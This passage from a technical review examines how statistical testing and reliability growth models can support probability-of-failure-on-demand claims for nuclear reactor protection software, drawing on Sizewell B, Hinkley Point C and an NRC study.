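Some of these obstacles depend only on how fast testers can work. Butler and Finelli noted that their argument has an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. They kept the target of one failure in a billion ten-hour periods and assumed that each test takes a tenth of a second. A system that receives ten inputs a second then needs 1.14 million years of testing, one that receives an input every hour needs 32 years, and one that receives an input every month needs 16 days. They considered these figures optimistic because slower systems usually do more computing for each input and somebody has to check the answers. They set the exception aside because the flight controls they were concerned with do not work this way.

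Reactor protection does work this way. If each simulated demand takes one minute, 46,050 tests take 32 days of continuous running. At ten minutes each, they take 320 days, or 32 days on ten simulators at once. Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that fast, cheap computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. They had shown how much testing each claim needs and left readers to judge whether that much was feasible. They thought it absurd to apply one limit to all systems, because some protection systems need only a few lines of code while an air traffic control network is enormous.

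If computing power were the only limit, testing could in principle support much stronger claims. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the protection system of the UK EPR, a reactor then proposed for Britain, had a required pfd of 1 in a billion. Demonstrating this at 99% confidence takes 4.6 billion failure-free tests. If each test lasted one minute, a single simulator would need almost 8,800 years, but 10,000 simulators would finish in under eleven months.

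Even then the result would not justify the claim, because other doubts would outweigh the statistical one. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the simulator or the oracle has a flaw that would hide failures. A run that gives 99% confidence if both are sound then leaves up to 2% doubt in total. Ten times as many tests would remove almost all of the statistical 1%, but the doubt about the simulator and the oracle would remain.

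The operational profile sets a similar limit. Suppose the testers overlook a kind of demand that makes up 1 in 100,000 of the real ones, and the program always fails on it. This adds 1 in 100,000 to the pfd, which hardly matters for a claim of 1 in 1,000 but is ten times the total allowed by a claim of 1 in a million. More tests from the same profile would never reveal the problem. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) also cites work showing that small departures from the assumption that demands are independent can change the results substantially.

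These doubts matter more as the claimed pfd falls, so they matter much less for modest claims. Strigini and Littlewood cite the timing fault that delayed the first Space Shuttle launch. That fault had a more than 1 in 100 chance of causing a failure on any mission, so 459 realistic tests would have had at least a 99% chance of exposing it.

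## Statistical testing at Sizewell B and later plants

Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in Suffolk, was the first reactor in Britain to use computers for its main protection system. Regulators, government advisers and computer scientists argued for several years about whether anyone could show that the software was reliable enough. Tests using simulated demands provided part of the answer, and the operators of later British plants have planned larger tests of the same kind.

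### Two protection systems

The primary protection system, which Westinghouse supplied, has four channels, called divisions at this plant. All four run the same software, which has about 100,000 lines, and the reactor trips when two of the four signal a trip. A separate secondary system also has four channels and a two-out-of-four vote, but it is hard-wired and contains no computers.

The safety case needed a pfd of 1 in 1,000 from the primary system and 1 in 10,000 from the secondary, according to Littlewood and colleagues. The older technology therefore had to be ten times as reliable as the computers. If the two systems fail independently, the chance that both fail on a demand is

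1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000.

The target of 1 in 10 million depends on the assumption that the two systems fail independently. If the secondary system fails 1 time in 100, rather than 1 time in 10,000, on the demands that defeat the primary, the combined figure is 1 in 100,000, a hundred times worse. Littlewood and colleagues thought that nobody should believe a claim of complete independence between two software systems. They saw a better argument for a very simple hard-wired back-up, because its simplicity can give assessors confidence that it is free of some kinds of design fault. They thought the benefit of such a back-up has to rest on that argument rather than on multiplying the two figures.

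The combined figure also applies to only some demands. A minister told Parliament in June 1989 that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary against the "less unlikely" ones (Hansard, 1989). For rare events the primary system acts alone, with its pfd of 1 in 1,000. This can be reasonable because, if the systems are independent, an event that happens once a year and is covered by both goes unprotected once in 10 million years, as often as an event that happens once in 10,000 years and is covered only by the primary system.

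It is less clear whether Nuclear Electric, the plant's owner, first claimed 1 in 10,000 for the primary system and later relaxed the claim. Littlewood and colleagues report that in 1991 the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, ONR's predecessor, judged that software could support a claim of up to 1 in 10,000 if the operator met a long list of conditions, and that 1 in 100,000 would be impracticable to demonstrate. They describe the Sizewell B claim as more modest than this limit, but do not say it replaced an earlier one. The plant could tolerate the weaker claim because its other protection made its calculated risk insensitive, over some range, to the primary system's reliability.

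Both figures depended more on judgement about shared causes of failure than on data on component failures. Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system*, reported that each system met its requirement. The reliability that could be claimed was limited by the common-cause failure rates that the assessors had assigned to the two systems, rather than by random hardware failures.

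### Objections to the software

A minister said in Hansard (1991) that the inspectorate would not let Nuclear Electric load fuel until the inspectorate had assessed the protection systems. In July 1992 The Independent's *Doubts are voiced on Sizewell safety* (1992) reported that the government's advisory committee on nuclear safety had raised formal concerns. Its members thought the software was so complex that it was bound to contain undetected design faults, and they worried that the back-up system did not cover every fault in the plant. They wanted Nuclear Electric to act before loading fuel, which was planned for the end of 1993. The inspectorate had separately asked the company to consider extending the back-up system as a "prudent" measure. Nuclear Electric denied that the back-up system was inadequate and said it would meet its legal duty to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

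The British Computer Society, the professional body for computing, also criticised the system in an open letter to the inspectorate the following January. Wilkie (1993), in *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell*, reported its two main complaints. The society called it unsatisfactory to depend on every item in a program of 100,000 lines. It also found gaps in the demonstration that the program conformed to its specification, so errors might remain. It made seven recommendations and suggested upgrading the hard-wired system. Brian Wichmann, who chaired the society's group, accepted that Nuclear Electric had "done a good job" but doubted whether anyone could rely on so much code.

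Roy White, who managed control and instrumentation at Sizewell for Nuclear Electric, called the letter very positive and promised a response. He said the overall safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly. By March the company had decided that nothing in the letter undermined its case and that the system needed no changes, according to Hansard (1993). The inspectorate told the society that it was already addressing every safety issue the letter raised.

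White was right that software with faults can still meet a target of 1 in 1,000. His argument is strongest where the hard-wired secondary system backs up the software, and weaker for the rare events that only the software covers. This is why the dispute about the software kept returning to the secondary system. Extending that system would have reduced the plant's dependence on the software without anyone having to settle how good the software was.

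The complaint about conformity to the specification needed a different answer. One possibility was static analysis, which examines code without running it. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes that work. Another possibility was testing, which can put an upper bound on how often the remaining errors would cause a failure, even if it doesn't find them.

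### The dynamic tests

Nuclear Electric called its programme dynamic testing, because the inputs changed over time as they would in a real event. Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]*, described a plan to run the tests in the second half of 1992 on a representative set of the equipment. Rolls-Royce and Associates built the test harness, the apparatus that supplies the simulated signals.

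Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, explain how tests of this kind work. The testers first list the events that could require a trip, such as a loss of coolant, a pump failure or a control rod fault, and estimate how often each occurs. For each event they need the transient, which is how temperature, pressure, coolant flow and neutron flux change during the event. The test harness feeds these values to the protection system as if they came from the plant's sensors. Because the software resets after each trip, the tests can follow one another quickly, provided that the response does not depend on how long the system has been running.

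The test oracle is fairly simple because every simulated transient should produce a trip, but checking only for a trip signal would have missed some failures. A trip that comes too late is also a failure, and the pfd requirement at Sizewell B included keeping the reactor safe after the trip.

Bishop and Povyakalo report that the final version of the software went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a pfd of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence, about 400 more than that claim requires. If none fails, 5,000 demands support a bound of 1 in 1,086 at 99% confidence, or a best estimate of about 1 in 7,200. Littlewood and colleagues put the average length of a test at about five minutes, so 5,000 tests take about 17 days of continuous running. The 46,050 tests needed for a claim of 1 in 10,000 would have taken about 160 days on the same equipment.

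Littlewood and colleagues describe the evidence in a way that is hard to reconcile with this account. They write that the assessors, including the inspectorate, relied on the development process, analysis of the finished product and dynamic testing when they agreed that the software met its target of 1 in 1,000. Others thought Nuclear Electric should also have tested the software with statistically representative demands, which would have allowed a direct estimate of the pfd. That objection would make little sense if the 5,000 demands had already followed the operational profile. The study group was probably well informed, since it included a member of Nuclear Electric's engineering division.

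One possible explanation is that each simulated transient was realistic but the mixture was not. May, Hughes and Lunn (1995) make this distinction in *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software*. A reliability estimate requires test inputs that the plant could have produced, in the right proportions. If the proportions at Sizewell B were wrong, the 5,000 tests were still strong evidence of good behaviour, but the figure of 99% does not strictly follow from them.

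There was also a good reason to depart from the operational profile at this plant. Suppose that 1 demand in 100 comes from events covered only by the primary system. A sample of 5,000 demands drawn from the operational profile then contains about 50 of them, and 50 successes support a bound of only about 1 in 11 for those events at 99% confidence. The other 4,950 tests would cover events that a second system also handles. Testers worried about the rare events would want many more of them in the sample, but would then have to reweight the results to obtain an overall pfd.

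The disagreement was about how much confidence the assessors should have in the figure of 1 in 1,000, which nobody disputed. Littlewood and colleagues found no objective principle for deciding whether the extra confidence was necessary. They also thought the whole exercise very expensive for the modest reliability that the inspectorate accepted. Nuclear Electric's own independent assessment took about as much effort as the supplier spent developing the system.

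### When tests of one division count for all four

Bishop and Povyakalo (2022) point out in *Optimising the Reliability that can be Claimed for a Software-based System* that the testers had only one of the four divisions to test. Whether 5,000 tests of one division count as 5,000 tests of the whole system depends on how faults in different divisions can coincide. Bishop and Povyakalo worked out a general answer in their 2020 paper, long after the plant started up.

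With a two-out-of-four vote, the system fails to trip if any three divisions fail together. Suppose three divisions share a fault that makes them all fail on a fraction q of demands, and there are no other faults. If those three divisions have had n tests between them, the chance that every test succeeds is (1 − q)ⁿ. As with a single system, the results are compatible with any q up to about ln(1/α)/n, where α is 0.01 for 99% confidence.

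An assessor does not know which three divisions might share a fault, and so has to assume the least favourable case, which is the three with the fewest tests. It makes no difference if several sets of divisions have shared faults. If set k fails with probability pₖ and has nₖ tests, the results limit the sum of all the products pₖnₖ to about ln(1/α). The largest total failure probability within that limit comes from putting all of it on the set with the smallest nₖ. The bound for the system is therefore

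pfd ≤ ln(1/α) / N_min,

where N_min is the number of tests on the least-tested set of divisions whose joint failure would defeat the system. This calculation never assumes that divisions fail independently.

When all four divisions run identical software, a demand that causes one copy to fail causes all four to fail. The only combination of failures to consider is therefore all four together, and a test of any one division counts in full. The table applies the formula to 5,000 failure-free tests at 99% confidence.

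| How the 5,000 tests are divided | Bound if all four divisions run the same software | Bound if each division runs different software |
|---|---|---|
| All on one division | 1 in 1,086 | none |
| 2,500 on each of two divisions | 1 in 1,086 | 1 in 543 |
| 1,250 on each division | 1 in 1,086 | 1 in 814 |

Sizewell B's divisions ran identical software, so testing only one of them did not weaken the claim. Had the software differed, the other three would have been untested, and the results could not have ruled out their failing together on every demand. A claim of one failure in 1,000 demands would then have needed about 6,140 tests, spread evenly over the four divisions.

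Using different software in each division weakens the claim, although it is usually a way to make a system more reliable. Four different programs may well fail together less often than four copies, but tests of one program provide less evidence about the other three. The formula gives the worst pfd that the evidence allows, which can be far above the true one. Bishop and Povyakalo say that a tighter bound would need a justified limit on how many failures the programs share, and that finding one would take further research.

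The result holds only if the arrangement for tolerating faults is fixed in advance and the behaviour of one division does not depend on the state of another, as it would if a division took over from a failed one. Software that behaves differently while technicians have another division out of service would break the second condition, unless the tests included that state. The bound also assumes that the voting works, and it does not cover hardware failures, which are calculated separately.

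"Identical" must also be read strictly. Bishop and Povyakalo treat divisions as different if they have different ancillary functions, and Littlewood and colleagues regard calibration data as another form of software. An assessor who relies on tests of one division therefore has to check that the others have the same data as well as the same program.

In less regular systems, dividing the tests equally may not give the best bound. For example, a system might need component A and either B or C, all with different software. With 3,000 tests in total and 95% confidence, 1,000 tests on each component support a pfd of 3 in 1,000, because the system fails if A fails. Putting 1,500 on A and 750 on each of the others improves the bound to 2 in 1,000. In their later paper, Bishop and Povyakalo use linear programming to find the best division for any structure. In one of their examples, the best division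 gives one component no tests, because testing others strengthens the claim more.

### Dungeness B and Hinkley Point C

The same community of engineers ran the next campaigns. Much of this account of them comes from *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations*, which the University of Bristol wrote for a national assessment of research and which therefore presents the method favourably. John May's group at Bristol developed statistical testing for the nuclear industry from the late 1990s. In one early trial, the group applied it to turret control software that had already been through standard industrial tests. It found every fault those tests had found, and some they had missed.

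At Dungeness B, an older gas-cooled station in Kent, EDF Energy used statistical testing on a replacement for the obsolete computer system that handled the operators' alarms. An alarm system informs the operators but does not itself shut the reactor down, so this was a less demanding case than reactor protection. The engineers aimed to support a high-confidence claim about the failure probability of the more important parts of the software. Modest claims require fewer tests. For example, a claim of 1 in 100 at 99% confidence needs 459 tests, which take about 38 hours at five minutes each.

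Hinkley Point C in Somerset is the largest planned use of the method in Britain. The University of Bristol quotes the developer's 2017 plan to run 50,000 tests on the final release of the protection software, for 99% confidence. If none failed, the tests would support a pfd of about 1 in 10,900. This is about ten times stronger than the Sizewell B claim but far weaker than the 1 in a billion once required of protection for this reactor design, so other systems would have to provide the remaining reliability. At Sizewell B's rate of five minutes a test, the tests would take 174 days on one rig.

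The plan covers both the core of the protection system and the units that connect it to other equipment. If the two run different software and a failure of either could prevent a trip, tests of one do not count as tests of the other. As at Sizewell B, the testers do not have the complete system available.

Even good software, with a true pfd of 1 in 100,000, would have only about a 61% chance of passing all 50,000 tests. Bishop and Povyakalo expect that after a failure the developers would correct the software and restart from the first test, the practice that Littlewood and Wright criticised. A single failure late in the campaign could therefore delay the project by months.

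In March 2024, when the protection system was at an earlier stage, ONR inspected the functional testing of version 2 of the software at the supplier Framatome's facility in Erlangen, Germany (ONR, 2024). Version 2 was effectively the release intended for the site. ONR found the test arrangements appropriate and asked only for minor improvements in how staff controlled and recorded changes to test procedures. Functional tests check that the system meets each requirement, using inputs that engineers choose. They can find faults efficiently, but passing them all does not give a probability of failure on demand, because the inputs are not drawn at random from the operational profile.

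According to the University of Bristol, Hitachi drew up similar plans for statistical testing in 2015 and Westinghouse in 2017, both for reactors they were offering in Britain.

### Drawing demands from a risk model

In the United States, the NRC turned to statistical testing because it wanted reliability figures for digital systems for use in PSA-based decisions and lacked an adequate method for producing them. Brookhaven National Laboratory developed a statistical testing method for a safety system in a test reactor, and the NRC published the study in 2017 as NUREG/CR-7234.

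Brookhaven's team used the reactor's existing risk model to identify the situations in which the safety system would have to act. They then simulated each situation with RELAP5, a program that calculates how coolant and heat behave during reactor accidents, to obtain realistic inputs for the digital system.

A PSA has an advantage over a list of demands that engineers draw up specially for testing, because it already contains estimated frequencies for the events it covers, and these can serve as the weights in an operational profile. The resulting pfd then refers to the same demands as the PSA that will use it. However, the tests will also omit any event that the risk analysts overlooked, and agreement between the tests and the PSA will not reveal the gap.

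A single average pfd can still give misleading results in a PSA, which multiplies probabilities along each accident sequence separately. Software might handle every common demand correctly but fail on half of the demands in one rare sequence. Its average pfd would be very low, but the correct pfd for that sequence would be 1 in 2. Analysts who draw their tests from the risk model can at least see how many tests each sequence received, and run more for those in which the digital system matters most.

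### Running the tests on simulated hardware

Each of these campaigns needs real equipment, which is scarce and often arrives late in construction. Luping Chen and John May at the University of Bristol have studied running the protection software on a simulation of its hardware instead. The university describes their 2017 model as the first that can estimate a system's reliability this way. Since a simulation can be copied, thousands of tests could run at the same time. With 1,000 copies at five minutes a test, 46,050 tests would take less than four hours, and the 4.6 million tests for a claim of 1 in a million would take 16 days.

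The university says that such testing could support reliability claims beyond the limits proposed in the literature. But the 2017 paper was a study of theoretical feasibility, and faster testing removes only one of the obstacles. The simulated hardware must also behave like the real hardware in every respect that affects the result, including timing and the handling of memory or communications faults.

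Comparing the two directly does not get round this. The real system can fail only on demands where the simulated one also fails or where the two behave differently, so

real pfd ≤ simulated pfd + chance that the two differ.

Millions of simulated tests can make the first term very small. Testers can bound the second term by comparison alone only if they run the same demands on the real equipment, and 5,000 comparisons without a difference show only that the simulation and the equipment differ on fewer than about 1 demand in 1,086, at 99% confidence. The same 5,000 tests on the real equipment would have supported an equal bound on the probability of failure without any simulation. A stronger claim therefore needs another reason to trust the simulation, such as a detailed analysis of how the processor executes the program.

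Simulated hardware is more immediately useful for finding faults before the real equipment exists, when they are cheaper to correct. For a project in Hinkley Point C's position, running a million simulated demands before the formal test campaign would probably expose a fault that affects 1 demand in 100,000. Such a fault could otherwise stop the campaign after months of testing.

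## How closely test demands match real demands

Because the pfd depends on the operational profile, failure-free tests support a claim only about the mixture of demands that the testers used. ONR warns its inspectors that much of the effort in statistical testing goes into specifying the profile and building the test harness. Strigini and Littlewood report that for telephone software, developing the profile was the largest part of the work and took between a person-week and a person-year. Engineers can't build a reactor protection system's profile entirely from counts of past events, as they can with telephone calls, because some of the events the system must handle have never happened.

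### Building the profile

There are far too many possible demands to give each one its own probability, so testers divide them into classes, such as pump failures and pipe breaks. They then need a frequency for each class and a way to generate individual demands within it.

In a Brookhaven study for the NRC, *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System*, Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017) tested the system that controls an experimental cooling loop in the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho. The system also trips the reactor when conditions in the loop become abnormal. The reactor's risk model lists cutsets, the smallest combinations of component failures that lead to a given event. The team drew 10,000 samples from the 200 leading cutsets, in proportion to their estimated frequencies.

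A cutset may include a valve closing without specifying how fast. The team therefore wrote 13 models of how failures develop. For a flow-control valve, for example, they picked a random closing time between 15 and 45 seconds. These details went into the RELAP5 simulations that supplied the test inputs.

May and colleagues had earlier done something similar for reactor protection software. They added randomness to an existing deterministic plant model so that its outputs followed the distribution expected in operation. This is often cheaper than writing a new simulator, but the random variations have to preserve the relationships between measurements. In Strigini and Littlewood's example of a program that handles hospital patients, 45% of patients are male and 10% are pregnant, so a tester who draws sex and pregnancy independently will produce pregnant men. Varying coolant temperature and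 pressure independently could likewise produce states that no reactor can reach.

Test demands also need realistic sensor noise. Two neighbouring thermocouples should give nearly the same reading, so Strigini and Littlewood suggest generating one reading and adding a small random error to obtain the other. Small errors matter most near a set point, where they can change when the trip occurs. Chu and colleagues found that a few trips came early or late, which they attributed to inaccuracy in the analogue input and output modules.

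Even with a correct profile, random sampling can miss a rare class of demand. If a class makes up 1 in 5,000 demands, there is a 37% chance that 5,000 random tests will include none from it. Testers can avoid this by setting the number of tests for each class in proportion to its share of demands, then drawing tests at random within each class. The usual bound still holds, because an inadequate system is no more likely to pass tests chosen this way than tests drawn entirely at random.

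### Errors in the simulator and the oracle

No simulator reproduces a plant exactly, and an inaccuracy matters if it prevents the conditions that would trigger a fault from occurring in tests. Strigini and Littlewood describe software that must choose between waiting messages. If the simulator runs more slowly than the real plant, messages arrive less often and usually only one is waiting. A fault in how the software chooses could then go undetected no matter how many tests are run.

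A misunderstanding of the plant can be worse, because it may affect both the simulator and the software's specification. Suppose engineers wrongly believe that pressure always falls when a certain valve sticks open. They specify a trip on low pressure, and their simulator produces low pressure whenever the valve sticks. The system passes every test, but in the real plant the pressure rises and the system does not trip.

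The test oracle can share such errors too. An oracle that takes its trip time limits from the software's specification will accept a late trip if the specification wrongly allows it. A better method is to let the simulated reactor respond to the trip and check that its temperature and pressure stay within safe limits. This can reveal errors in the specification, unless the simulator contains the same error. When new equipment replaces old, testers can also run both on the same inputs and investigate every difference, but this will miss any error they share.

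If a test reveals an error in the specification, someone must decide whether to count it as a failure. By the usual definition the software did not fail, because it did what its specification required. Korhonen, Pulkkinen and Haapanen (1997), in *Statistical reliability assessment of software-based systems*, a study for the Finnish nuclear regulator, think testers should probably count it, because it casts doubt on the development process. A more direct reason applies if the reliability figure will go into a probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), since the reactor would have been unprotected whether the error was in the specification or the code.

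Korhonen and colleagues advise settling such questions before testing begins. One of the 10,000 Idaho tests appeared to fail, but the team could not reproduce the failure and blamed the test equipment. The results support a pfd of about 1 in 2,170 at 99% confidence if that failure is excluded, and about 1 in 1,510 if it is counted. The team may well have been right, but testers who make this decision after seeing the results have an incentive to blame the equipment.

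### When the real mixture differs from the test mixture

The frequencies in a profile are estimates, and for rare events they may be little more than guesses. The Finnish study warned that an approximate profile biases the reliability estimate. It considered the worst case to be a "too deterministic" profile, which concentrates tests in a small part of the possible inputs. The study left the full analysis for later work but suggested describing both the true and the approximate profile as Markov chains, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present one. A few numbers would then define each profile, making alternatives easier to compare.

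Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out a bound for the case where testers have the right classes but the wrong shares. Let pᵢ be the true share of class i among real demands, nᵢ the number of failure-free tests in that class, and qᵢ the unknown chance that the system fails on a demand of that class. Then

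pfd = Σ pᵢqᵢ.

The chance that all the tests succeed is the product of the terms (1 − qᵢ)^nᵢ, which is at most e^(−Σ nᵢqᵢ). At a confidence level of 1 − α, the assessor rejects any combination of qᵢ that would pass the tests with a probability below α. Every combination that remains satisfies

Σ nᵢqᵢ ≤ ln(1/α).

The assessor then looks for the largest pfd within this limit. To add a given amount to the pfd, a class with many tests for its true share uses up more of the limit than a class with few. The worst case therefore puts all the failures in the class with the fewest tests relative to its true share:

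pfd ≤ ln(1/α) × the largest pᵢ/nᵢ.

If the test shares match the real ones, every pᵢ/nᵢ equals 1/N, where N is the total number of tests, and the formula gives the familiar bound of ln(1/α)/N.

Suppose a system has passed 46,052 tests, of which 90% (41,447) simulated pump failures and 10% (4,605) simulated valve failures. The table shows how the bound changes with the shares of pump and valve failures among real demands.

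| Real share of pump failures | Real share of valve failures | Bound on the pfd at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 1.1 in 10,000 |
| 90% | 10% | 1.0 in 10,000 |
| 70% | 30% | 3.0 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 5.0 in 10,000 |

With a 70/30 split, the ratio for valve failures is 0.3/4,605, and multiplying it by 4.605 gives 3 in 10,000. Bishop and Povyakalo interpret such a result as a loss of relevant tests. All 4,605 valve tests still count, but only 10,745 pump tests fit the new mixture, leaving a third of the original total. A shift towards the lightly tested class weakens the claim in direct proportion, while a shift towards the heavily tested class hardly affects it.

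The paper's example has five classes and 3,000 tests, which support a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence if the demand profile is right. The rarest class has 6 tests, or 0.2% of the total. If that class actually makes up 10.2% of demands, the formula gives a bound 51 times higher, at 51 in 1,000. An exact calculation gives 40 in 1,000; the formula's figure is higher because it overestimates the bound when a class has very few tests.

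An earlier formula by Wolfgang Ehrenberger, which multiplies ln(1/α) by the sum of all the pᵢ²/nᵢ, gives only about 6 in 1,000 for the same case, underestimating the bound by a factor of nearly seven. Bishop and Povyakalo print 2.07 in 1,000, apparently because they left out the factor ln(1/α), but their criticism of the formula is correct either way.

Bishop and Povyakalo also warn that an event engineers expect in 1 demand in a million might make up 1 in 10,000, which could raise the bound a hundredfold. This matters only for very strong claims, because a class of demands can never add more to the pfd than its share of all demands. If the claim is 1 in 1,000, such an event can raise the bound by at most about 10%, even if the system always fails on it.

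### Extra tests, wider profiles and margins

Adding tests only in the classes whose shares are uncertain is usually the remedy that needs the fewest. If a class's share might be higher than the estimate by Δp, adding N × Δp tests in that class keeps the original bound. In the example of pumps and valves, an operator who thinks valve failures could make up as much as 30% of demands needs 9,211 more valve tests. Keeping the bound by enlarging the whole set in its original 90/10 proportions would take about 92,100 more tests.

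For rare events, Bishop and Povyakalo suggest a minimum number of tests per class. With 50 rare classes and a minimum of five tests each, a campaign of 4,600 tests grows by at most 250. With five extra tests for a class, the overall bound holds as long as the class's true share of demands exceeds the estimate by no more than about 1 in 920. But five tests provide very little evidence about the class itself, because at 99% confidence five successes are compatible with a system that fails on 60% of such demands. This is a serious weakness if a PSA uses the figure for that class separately.

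Another remedy is to cover a whole range of profiles. If the operator can defend only an upper limit on each class's share, the number of tests needed in every class is

nᵢ = ln(1/α) × (upper limit on the share) / (target pfd).

If there are 50 classes of demand, each making up at most 10% of real demands, a claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000 demands at 99% confidence needs 461 tests per class, or about 23,000 in all. This total is five times what a known demand profile would require. The extra testing is reasonable for a supplier who sells the same system to several plants. Strigini and Littlewood point out that a profile averaged across plants is useless when each plant needs its own licence.

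The third option is to run no more tests and add a margin to the claim. The next table compares the three options for the pumps and valves example.

| Response | Total tests | Claim at 99% confidence | Real share of valve failures for which it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin on the claim | 46,052 | 3 in 10,000 | up to 30% |
| Extra valve tests | 55,263 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% to 30% |
| Full test for each class | 92,104 | 1 in 10,000 | any |

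A margin is most useful when testing has finished and the operator learns that the plant behaves differently from the estimate. Strigini and Littlewood recommend collecting data on real demands to check the estimate, and the formula then gives the revised claim immediately. For a rare class, though, a margin can be very wasteful. In the five-class example, it would have to be a factor of 40 or more, but adding 300 tests to the rarest class reduces it to 2.3, and adding 300 to every class makes it unnecessary.

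The extra tests must still be random draws from their class. Engineers who suspect a particular weakness should test it, but Strigini and Littlewood would exclude such hand-picked tests from the count. Testers who want to be cautious about errors in the profile can include the hand-picked tests that fail.

### Demands that no test represents

None of these remedies works for a class with no tests. The formula then divides by zero, and the worst case is simply that the system fails on every demand in the class. If untested demands make up a share u of the real ones,

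pfd ≤ u + the bound for the tested classes.

A margin helps here only if the operator knows how large u might be, and past demands provide little evidence about it. Strigini and Littlewood imagine a plant whose shutdown conditions have occurred ten times. Even if all ten events are on the testers' list, u could still be as high as 37% at 99% confidence. Showing that u is below 1 in 10,000 would take 46,050 recorded demands, all of them on the list. A fleet of 100 reactors, each with one demand every two years, would need about 920 years to record that many. For a strong reliability claim, the evidence that the list is complete must therefore come mainly from engineering analysis of what can go wrong in the plant.

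Gaps can also occur inside a class that has plenty of tests. Bishop and Povyakalo's bound allows for errors in the shares of the classes, but it assumes that the tests within each class are representative. A thousand simulated pipe breaks of the same size at the same place are close to the "too deterministic" profile that worried the Finnish authors. In the Idaho study, every test began with the reactor at 100% power. Chu and colleagues chose this for a demonstration and noted that a real application could use other power levels. Their simulation also only approximated failures in the outer cooling circuits, which may be among the main causes of the events they studied.

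Dividing a class more finely makes such gaps easier to see. For example, if low-power pipe breaks have their own class, testers can see that the class has no tests. But each added class needs its own frequency estimate, often from the same scarce data.

### Starting every test from the same state

ONR considers it essential that every test begins with the protection system in the same state. This keeps the tests independent, since data left over from one test could affect the next. The simulated plant's power level and other conditions should still vary, as they do in the real plant.

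Resetting the software before each test meets this requirement, but it leaves out demands that arrive after months of running. If the stored data have changed by then in a way that affects the software's response, those demands are another class that the tests don't cover.

Strigini and Littlewood recognise this conflict between independence and realism. For a telephone switch, they suggest running the software under load until its stored data are realistic, then treating calls that are far apart in time as practically independent. This is much harder for a protection system, which spends nearly all its time waiting. Simulating one day of normal operation before each of 4,603 tests would take 12.6 years on one simulator.

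An operator who cannot prove that the stored data are irrelevant could restart the channels regularly, one at a time, to keep the plant's system closer to the one tested. The longest period between restarts then limits how far the stored data can drift from the tested state. ONR also suggests running the complete system on site for an extended period before the plant starts up, for example 12 months for a reactor safety system of the highest class. This could reveal faults that develop slowly, but it would add few demands, if any, to the number of tests.

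## Reliability growth models and their ceiling

Reliability growth models use a program's history of failures and repairs, whereas a count of failure-free tests uses only the record of the final version. Testers record how long the program runs before each failure, and programmers correct each fault as it appears. Analysts then fit a curve to the lengthening gaps between failures and extend it to predict the future failure rate. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini considered these models the most mature techniques for assessing software dependability.

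### Fitting a curve to failures

The Jelinski-Moranda model of 1972 assumes that a program starts with N faults, that each causes failures at the same rate φ, and that programmers remove each fault perfectly as soon as it causes a failure. It also assumes a stable operational profile. After i repairs, the failure rate is

λ = φ(N − i),

and the average time to the next failure is 1/λ.

Analysts choose the values of N and φ that make the observed gaps most probable. Suppose a program fails five times, after gaps of 10, 12, 15, 20 and 30 hours. The best fit is N = 6 and φ = 1/60 per hour, so one fault remains and the next failure should come after 60 hours on average. The estimate depends heavily on the last gap, as the table shows.

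| Fifth gap | Estimated initial faults | Predicted average time to next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 7.8 | 30 hours |
| 30 hours | 6 | 60 hours |
| 50 hours | 5 | no further failures |

With a fifth gap of 50 hours, the model implies that the program is now perfect, based on five failures and less than five days of running.

The Goel-Okumoto model of 1979 treats failures as a Poisson process whose rate falls smoothly with running time t instead of dropping at each repair:

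λ(t) = a b e^(−bt).

Here a is the total number of failures expected if testing continued forever, and b is the rate at which each fault causes failures. With a = 6 and b = 1/60, the failure rate falls from one in 10 hours at the start to one in 43 hours at the end of the example's 87 hours of running time.

Both models give every fault the same rate. If the rates differ, fault i is still in the program after time t with probability e^(−λᵢt), where λᵢ is its own rate. The expected failure rate is then

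θ(t) = Σ λᵢ e^(−λᵢt), summed over all N faults.

No single model predicts well for every program. Littlewood and Strigini recommended applying several to the same data and checking each model's earlier predictions against the failures that followed. They thought this gave accurate predictions in many cases, but only for fairly modest reliability goals.

### Why returns diminish

Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early in testing, so programmers remove them first. Suppose a program has one fault that causes a failure every 100 hours on average and 100 faults that each cause one every 100,000 hours. The first 1,000 hours of testing almost certainly remove the first fault and cut the failure rate by a factor of 11. The next 1,000 hours cut it by about 1%.

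Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in test data from a command and control system. They used a growth model to estimate the mean time to failure at various points during testing.

| Failures so far | Total running time | Estimated mean time to failure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

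Between the first row and the last, the testers ran the program for nearly 12 times as long, but the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. These figures come from one program and one model, though Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern consistently in their other work. A better model would not remove the pattern, because a program that seldom fails produces little information about its remaining faults.

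As noted earlier, about a third of the faults in Adams's 1984 data on large IBM systems each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years. Such faults come to light because many customers run the same software; on 10,000 machines, each would cause an error about every six months. A single machine with 1,000 such faults would fail every five years on average, and correcting one fault would lengthen that interval by less than two days.

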